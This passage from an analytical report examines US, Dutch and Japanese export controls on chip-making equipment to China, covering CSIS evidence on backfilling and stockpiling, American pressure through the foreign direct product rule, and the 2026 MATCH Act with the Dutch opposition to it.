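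Bown wanted the intelligence shared with trade and finance ministers too, so that the rest of economic policy would fit the controls. In 2019 and 2020, the Trump administration's Commerce Department was restricting sales of chips and equipment to China while the president's trade negotiator was pressing Beijing to buy more of both under the Phase One trade deal. Allies could hardly take the danger seriously when the American government was promoting the same exports. The problem came back in 2025. According to Lind and Mastanduno, the second Trump administration restricted sales of chip design software and Nvidia's H20 chip in April and had allowed them again by August, reportedly in return for Chinese concessions on critical minerals.

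The United States, Japan and Europe were all subsidising new chip factories, which would need machines. Bown wrote that this demand could offset part of what American, Dutch and Japanese toolmakers lost in China.

Orders from subsidised factories in the United States would soften the loss of sales to China, but in most circumstances they would not change an ally's decision. Those factories will buy ASML's machines whether or not the Dutch government restricts exports to China, so the Netherlands can stay out and keep the Chinese orders as well. The exception is a toolmaker with more orders than it can fill. It can sell the machines barred from China to other customers, so the ally gives up little by joining while the order book stays full.

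The subsidies would do more if governments tied them to adopting the controls. For instance, governments could spend public money only on machines from countries that had adopted them. Congress had already set a condition of this general kind by barring companies that took money under the CHIPS Act of 2022 from materially expanding chip manufacturing in China. Governments could also limit the research consortium that Bown proposed in 2021 to participating countries, although he did not suggest this. Park (2026), in *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work*, says more directly that the United States must offset the uneven costs its controls impose on allied economies.

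Conditions of this sort can also do harm. Bown reports that many allies panicked over the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 because its tax credits discriminated against their electric vehicle industries, which looked like "America first" again. The Biden administration had set up a Trade and Technology Council with the European Union to prevent such quarrels, but Congress wrote the law. Bown therefore wanted the administration to convince Congress to become "an equal partner" in the effort. He did not say how, and the Toshiba affair suggests that this may be his hardest condition to meet.

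### Who would belong to a new group

The January article sets out conditions for cooperation but contains no design for a new institution. Bown does not say which countries should belong to one, how they should vote, or what should happen to a member that fails to enforce the rules, although his account of CoCom raises these questions.

In June, Bown (2023) discussed export controls and the World Trade Organization in *The Challenge of Export Controls*. He explained a US proposal to send a dispute over an export restriction straight to arbitration once a government had defended the restriction on security grounds. That government's trading partners could then restrict their own trade in proportion, which Bown thought would discourage overuse of the security excuse. He also wanted legal help for poorer countries that might accidentally break other countries' controls. Neither idea would coordinate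 the suppliers of chip-making equipment.

In *How export restrictions threaten economic security*, Bown (2025) comes closer to a rule for such a group. He argues that countries that want to improve their economic security together must also accept limits on the export restrictions they use against each other. Such a promise would give the Netherlands or Japan some protection against the beggar-thy-neighbour policies that Bown warned about in 2020.

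Kazuto Suzuki, a University of Tokyo professor who advises Japan's trade ministry, has been more definite about membership. In an interview with Chip Capitols, *Japanese Chip Policy in an "Economic National Security" Era*, he calls Wassenaar obsolete and the agreement between Japan, the United States and the Netherlands "a start, but it's not very convincing". He would prefer a group of about 10 to 15 countries, though he doesn't offer a detailed plan. He says Japan needs a body of this kind because its export controls had always followed lists drawn up by international groups before the chip restrictions.

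Bown thought that allies could sometimes escape Chinese retaliation by blaming Washington, but that their leaders would eventually have to convince their own voters. Suzuki also confirms this, saying that US pressure gave the Japanese government "a good excuse" to accept the limits and that Japan hides behind the United States too much.

Lawfare focuses less on membership than on what the members would do for each other. It recommends that the United States and its allies coordinate export controls, invest jointly in reducing their dependence on China, and share information extensively. The investment would give an ally something in return for its lost sales. Suzuki's remark does not include such an exchange, and Bown's article includes it only loosely.

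The right size for the group depends on what it is meant to control. The United States, the Netherlands and Japan dominate the supply of chip-making equipment, so those three governments may be enough to control complete machines. Controls on chips would also need Taiwan and South Korea. Adding a supplier country removes a source of backfilling, but under CoCom's voting rule it also adds a veto and possibly a dispute like the one between Japan and South Korea in 2019.

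The US government may not want a group of any size. Emily Benson, an analyst of export controls, told the Institut Montaigne that the United States was moving away from long multilateral negotiations towards one-on-one talks, where it can get bigger concessions. Separate talks are quicker, but neither the Dutch nor the Japanese government can be sure that the other will give up the same sales.

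## The Dutch and Japanese restrictions and the disputes over them, 2023 to 2026

The agreement that the United States, the Netherlands and Japan reached in late January 2023 has no public text. Gregory Allen reports in CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* that some officials preferred to call it an "understanding" because they had not settled all the details. People who knew the terms told CSIS that the Netherlands and Japan would restrict sales of advanced lithography machines to China and stop their firms from selling China substitutes for the American equipment it could no longer buy. Allen thought the governments kept quiet in the hope that China would retaliate less.

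### What the two governments restricted

Japan acted first, adding 23 types of chip-making equipment to its list of items that need an export licence on 23 July 2023. Eleven of them are deposition machines, and the rest clean, heat, print, etch or inspect wafers. Japanese companies can use a simpler procedure for sales to 42 friendly countries and territories, but they need individual approval for sales anywhere else. The rules do not name China, which is by far the largest buyer outside the 42.

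The Dutch rules took effect on 1 September 2023 and do not name China either. They require a licence to export certain deposition machines and ASML's more advanced immersion DUV machines from the European Union. Immersion machines shine light through a film of water, which lets them print finer patterns than other DUV machines. The Dutch government had already stopped licensing EUV sales to China in 2019, after the United States persuaded it to cancel a licence for a sale to SMIC.

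EU law sets a common list of dual-use items but lets a member state add others for reasons of public security, and the Dutch government used that power. It can also tighten its controls without publishing anything. CSIS gives the example of officials who used to judge each licence application on its merits and now refuse by default. The published rules therefore show which machines need a licence but not how many licences the government grants.

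The American rules went further than either ally's. They restricted 11 types of advanced machine throughout China and barred sales of more ordinary equipment to any Chinese factory that made advanced chips. SMIC could still buy the ordinary equipment for its factories making older 28-nanometre chips, but could buy neither for those making 14-nanometre chips. American firms also could not supply parts or advice where they could not supply the machine. The Dutch and Japanese rules are mainly lists of machines, so an unlisted machine could still go to an advanced factory. Most of the later disputes were about this gap.

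On 3 July 2023, three days after the Dutch government published its rules, China announced that it would require licences to export gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips. This looked like the retaliation Bown had expected, but the requirement applied to exports to all countries, so it does not show which government China meant to punish.

### The case for moving first

Bown had objected that the United States imposed its October 2022 controls alone. Allen gives two reasons why it did. Chinese chipmakers expected new controls and were buying machines as fast as they could, so a long negotiation would have let more machines through. Washington also wanted to prove that it would not ask its allies to bear costs it was unwilling to bear itself.

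Allen agreed with Bown that the policy would eventually have failed without the allies, but they differed about timing. According to Allen, no foreign company sold a substitute for the 11 types of machine on the American list. Dutch and Japanese firms had avoided those markets because winning even a small share from the American leaders would have required billions of dollars in research. A Chinese market without American competitors might have made that research worthwhile. Allen estimated that China would need decades to replace the machines by itself, but perhaps only a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help.

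On this account, backfilling starts small and grows, so a country can risk moving first if its allies follow soon. Japan's rules took effect nine and a half months after the American ones, and the Dutch rules almost eleven months after. Both took effect within the year or two that Allen gave.

The argument from speed is weaker for lithography. Allen considers the Dutch and Japanese hold over lithography even stronger than the American hold over other equipment. The October 2022 rules stopped American sales at once, but they also gave Chinese buyers warning to order ASML's DUV machines while they still could. A joint announcement of all three governments' rules would have given no such warning.

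It is unclear whether the allies would have agreed to that. The Biden administration had failed to persuade them to join before October 2022 but succeeded less than four months later. This timing supports Allen's second reason, although the Dutch and the Japanese may already have been close to agreeing.

### What equipment sales reveal

A later study by Allen for CSIS found in company accounts that the Chinese revenue of Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA grew faster than their revenue elsewhere in every year from 2016 to 2024, although the 2024 figure was partly an estimate. ASML, Tokyo Electron and Advantest, a Japanese maker of chip-testing machines, also did better in China than in the rest of the world. If backfilling had been the main effect of the controls, the American toolmakers should have lost ground in China while their foreign rivals gained, and the study did not find this.

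Allen's main explanation is stockpiling. Chinese chipmakers expected Washington to tighten its rules every year and bought machines before they needed them. In July 2024 the heads of ASML and ASM, a Dutch maker of deposition machines, said Chinese customers would probably soon buy less because they were struggling to "digest" what they had. Allen infers that many of the machines had not yet been installed. China was also building many factories for older chips, and most of the equipment for these was still legal to sell.

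The revenue figures cannot separate these causes. A Tokyo Electron machine adds to the company's Chinese revenue whether it replaces a banned American one, is stored for later, or makes car chips. Backfilling could therefore have occurred in the restricted categories while stockpiling raised everyone's sales. A researcher would need sales by machine type and factory to detect it, and the companies do not publish those figures. No one knows how much China would have bought without the controls, either.

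American export statistics can mislead in the other direction. In 2016 the three American toolmakers' sales to China were 1.1 times the value of US equipment exports to China. By 2024 the ratio was 3.1, because the companies were shipping more from factories abroad. Industry sources told CSIS that much of this shift began as a legal way around controls that covered only goods leaving the United States. The head of KLA told investors in 2020 that a new rule would affect machines from its California plant, and the company also had plants in Israel and Singapore. American companies were making these sales, but someone looking only at customs data could mistake them for backfilling by foreign companies.

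The evidence on Chinese toolmakers is also mixed. They supplied 9.6 percent of the equipment bought in China in 2023, or 15 percent by another estimate, and almost all of it was for older chips. Research spending by the eight largest listed Chinese toolmakers grew very quickly before and after the controls, though somewhat more slowly after 2021. Allen concludes that the controls made China more eager to replace foreign machines but did not clearly speed up their replacement. His data leave out Huawei's equipment subsidiaries, which do not publish accounts and may be among the most ambitious toolmakers.

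CSIS's *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*, by William Reinsch and colleagues, argues that the controls did greatly speed up China's effort. Settling the disagreement by comparing the years before and after 2022 is hard because Chinese firms started preparing for controls before they were imposed. Yangtze Memory, a leading Chinese maker of memory chips, began a campaign in 2019 to remove American technology from its supply chain. More than 800 people at the company and its suppliers worked on it full time, although no significant US control applied to the company yet.

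Allen's study is also relevant to how much an ally loses by joining the controls. ASML's finance chief said in July 2024 that the company based its sales forecasts on world demand for wafers, regardless of which country made them. If China cannot buy an advanced machine, a factory in Taiwan or the United States may buy it to make the same chips. The Netherlands then loses less than the value of ASML's lost Chinese orders. Such replacement sales are less likely for machines that make older chips, because few companies outside China want to build factories for those chips. They fear that Chinese producers will flood the market. The allies therefore permanently lose more of their sales each time the controls are extended to older machines.

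### From persuasion to pressure

The US government soon sought tighter controls than the allies had agreed to. In October 2023 it claimed the right to license sales of two older ASML immersion machines to advanced Chinese factories, on the grounds that the machines contained American parts. In July 2024, according to press reports, US officials told allies that they might use the foreign direct product rule if ASML and Tokyo Electron kept giving China access to advanced technology. That September the Dutch government began requiring its own licenses for the same two machines, so ASML applied to the Dutch government instead of the US government.

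In December 2024 the Commerce Department did extend the foreign direct product rule to more chip-making equipment, but it exempted machines from the Netherlands and Japan, the two allies whose cooperation mattered most. It did not exempt machines from Singapore, Malaysia or Israel, where American toolmakers had factories, so the rule closed much of the gap those companies had been using. Bown was the State Department's chief economist at the time of both the threat and the rule.

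The second Trump administration also pressured allied chipmakers. In June 2025, according to press reports, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC that he wanted to end their waivers. The waivers let the companies keep bringing American equipment into their factories in China.

### How the MATCH Act would work

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), or MATCH Act, would legally require the US government to carry out its threat against allies if they do not align their controls. Eleven members from both parties introduced it on 2 April. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* reports that the original bill would ban exports of DUV lithography machines to all of China and restrict five Chinese chip companies by name. Allies would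 have 150 days to adopt equivalent controls. After that, according to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, the Commerce Department would have to extend US jurisdiction to all chip-making tools that allies build with American technology.

A revised version, filed in June as the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), sets out the procedure in more detail:

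1. Within 90 days of the act becoming law, US officials consult allies and list the "chokepoint" machines and the Chinese factories that make advanced chips. They consider whether China already makes a comparable machine in large numbers.
2. Meanwhile, they ask the allies to refuse almost all sales of those machines to China and almost all sales of any relevant equipment to those factories. The allies would also have to require licences for servicing equipment already there.
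3. After 240 days, the officials certify that every allied supplier country has done this or name the ones that have not. They may extend the deadline once, by up to 60 days, if an ally is taking steps that they can verify.
4. If any country is on the list, the United States must impose its own controls on the equipment that country exports.

The United States could lift its controls on an ally that later complied, but would have to restore them if the ally became lax in granting licences. The section would expire after five years. The ban on listed machines would not apply to existing factories in China that non-Chinese companies such as Samsung own.

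American officials could enforce the controls by restricting parts. If an ASML machine needs an American component, Washington can forbid the use of that component in machines bound for China. The amendment mentions deep ultraviolet light sources, optics and lasers as possible chokepoints. Its definition of what the United States may control would cover nearly all modern machines, because it includes foreign goods with any controlled American content and goods containing a chip presumably made with American technology.

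The threat makes joining the controls more attractive to an ally. In the earlier worked example, joining cost an ally $6 billion in sales. If Washington can block those sales anyway, the ally loses them whether or not it joins, but joining lets its own officials decide on the licences. The threat works only while the ally's toolmakers need American parts, and it gives them a strong reason to replace those parts.

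### Who supports it, and where it stood in December 2026

Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, argues that China cannot make advanced chips without foreign tools and probably will not be able to for years. The MATCH Act would limit China's access to the most critical of these tools, he said in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026). Supporters also make a commercial argument, promising "a level playing field for U.S. and allied toolmakers" in the Office of Congressman Michael Baumgartner's *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*. American firms already face the stricter rules, so they would gain if their rivals faced them too.

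The committee approved the bill by 36 votes to 8 on 22 April. The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) has sponsors from both parties, including the Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer. In July, a news report on Senator Banks's website (Office of Senator Banks, 2026) listed the act among the measures going into a package of changes to the annual defence bill. American Compass, a conservative group that has lobbied for the act alongside Heritage Action and the Foundation for American Innovation, calls the Senate text a stronger version.

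By early December Congress had not passed the act, and negotiators were still discussing whether to attach it to the annual defence bill. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the link to the defence bill had made adoption much more likely and that his main priority was to undo that link, as Xinhua's *The Netherlands strongly opposes U.S. semiconductor export control bill* (2026) reports. The deadline for allies also remained uncertain, since reports in late November still gave it as 150 days rather than the 240 in the June text.

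The Dutch campaign against the bill grew quickly in November. The government called the bill's reach over ASML's sales unacceptable between partners, according to *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026). A week later in Beijing, the foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, opposed "unilateral decisions that have extraterritorial effect", as quoted in The News International's *Dutch minister comes forward about plans for US MATCH bill* (2026). Ten members of parliament filed a motion asking the government to press the European Commission to publicly reject the bill's extraterritorial provisions. In early December, the parliament wrote to Congress, warning that Washington could undermine the technological advantage it wants to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026).

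The Dutch have both a principle and a large commercial interest at stake. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that up to $9 billion in ASML sales is at risk.

### Can pressure on allies last?

Bown's articles on export controls from 2020 to 2025 all predate the MATCH Act, so he does not assess it in them. But the Dutch reaction is close to what he predicted in 2021, when he doubted that elected governments would tolerate extraterritorial controls for long. Sjoerdsma said his government would ask the US administration not to enforce the act if Congress adopted it (Stan 2026, *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*).

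The record of the previous three years favours the bill's supporters, because American pressure worked without other governments having to like it. The Netherlands criticised US restrictions in 2023 but introduced its own that year, and Stan notes that it has tightened them several times since. It decided to license the two older ASML machines after the United States made a claim over them and issued a threat. Taiwan publicly supported the foreign direct product rule in the October 2022 controls.

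Bown and Wang describe another successful case in their history of the chip industry. In 1986, the United States used the threat of tariffs to make Japan limit its chip exports and promise to buy more foreign chips. American firms were to supply 20 percent of the Japanese market by 1992, and when Japan missed the agreed goals, the United States put tariffs on Japanese computers and televisions. Bown and Wang think this was possible partly because Japan relied on the United States for military protection. Japan and the Netherlands still rely on that protection, which may explain why they have given way more often than Bown's argument suggests.

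The 1986 agreement put effective pressure on Japan, but it also raised chip prices, which helped South Korean and Taiwanese companies enter the market. The foreign direct product rule could similarly help rivals of the American toolmakers, as Bown feared, and there are early signs that it may. Industry sources told CSIS that Chinese customers now require equipment makers, both American and foreign, to keep US citizens out of the supply chain and ship from outside the United States. One Japanese executive said his company would build separate supply chains for the American and Chinese blocs.

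The United States threatened the Dutch and the Japanese in July 2024 but exempted them that December, so the strongest form of pressure on them remains untested. Their cooperation up to that December shows what a threat can achieve, but not what would happen if Washington carried it out. The MATCH Act would remove much of the discretion that allowed American officials to settle for less than they had asked for. It would also forbid those officials to use the 60-day extension in a way that harmed American companies' technological lead over allied ones. A Dutch official who already suspects that Washington uses security to help its own toolmakers would see that clause as confirmation.

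EU Trade Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič has stated the allies' objection in terms close to Bown's. *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026) quotes him as saying on 30 November, "Controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed." The article was published by People's Daily Online, a Chinese state outlet with an interest in publicising the dispute. Beijing has also made it riskier to give in to American pressure. Regulations it issued in April 2026 allow countermeasures against foreign extraterritorial controls that it considers unlawful. If China used them against companies that obey such controls, ASML could face American penalties for servicing a machine in China and Chinese penalties for refusing to.
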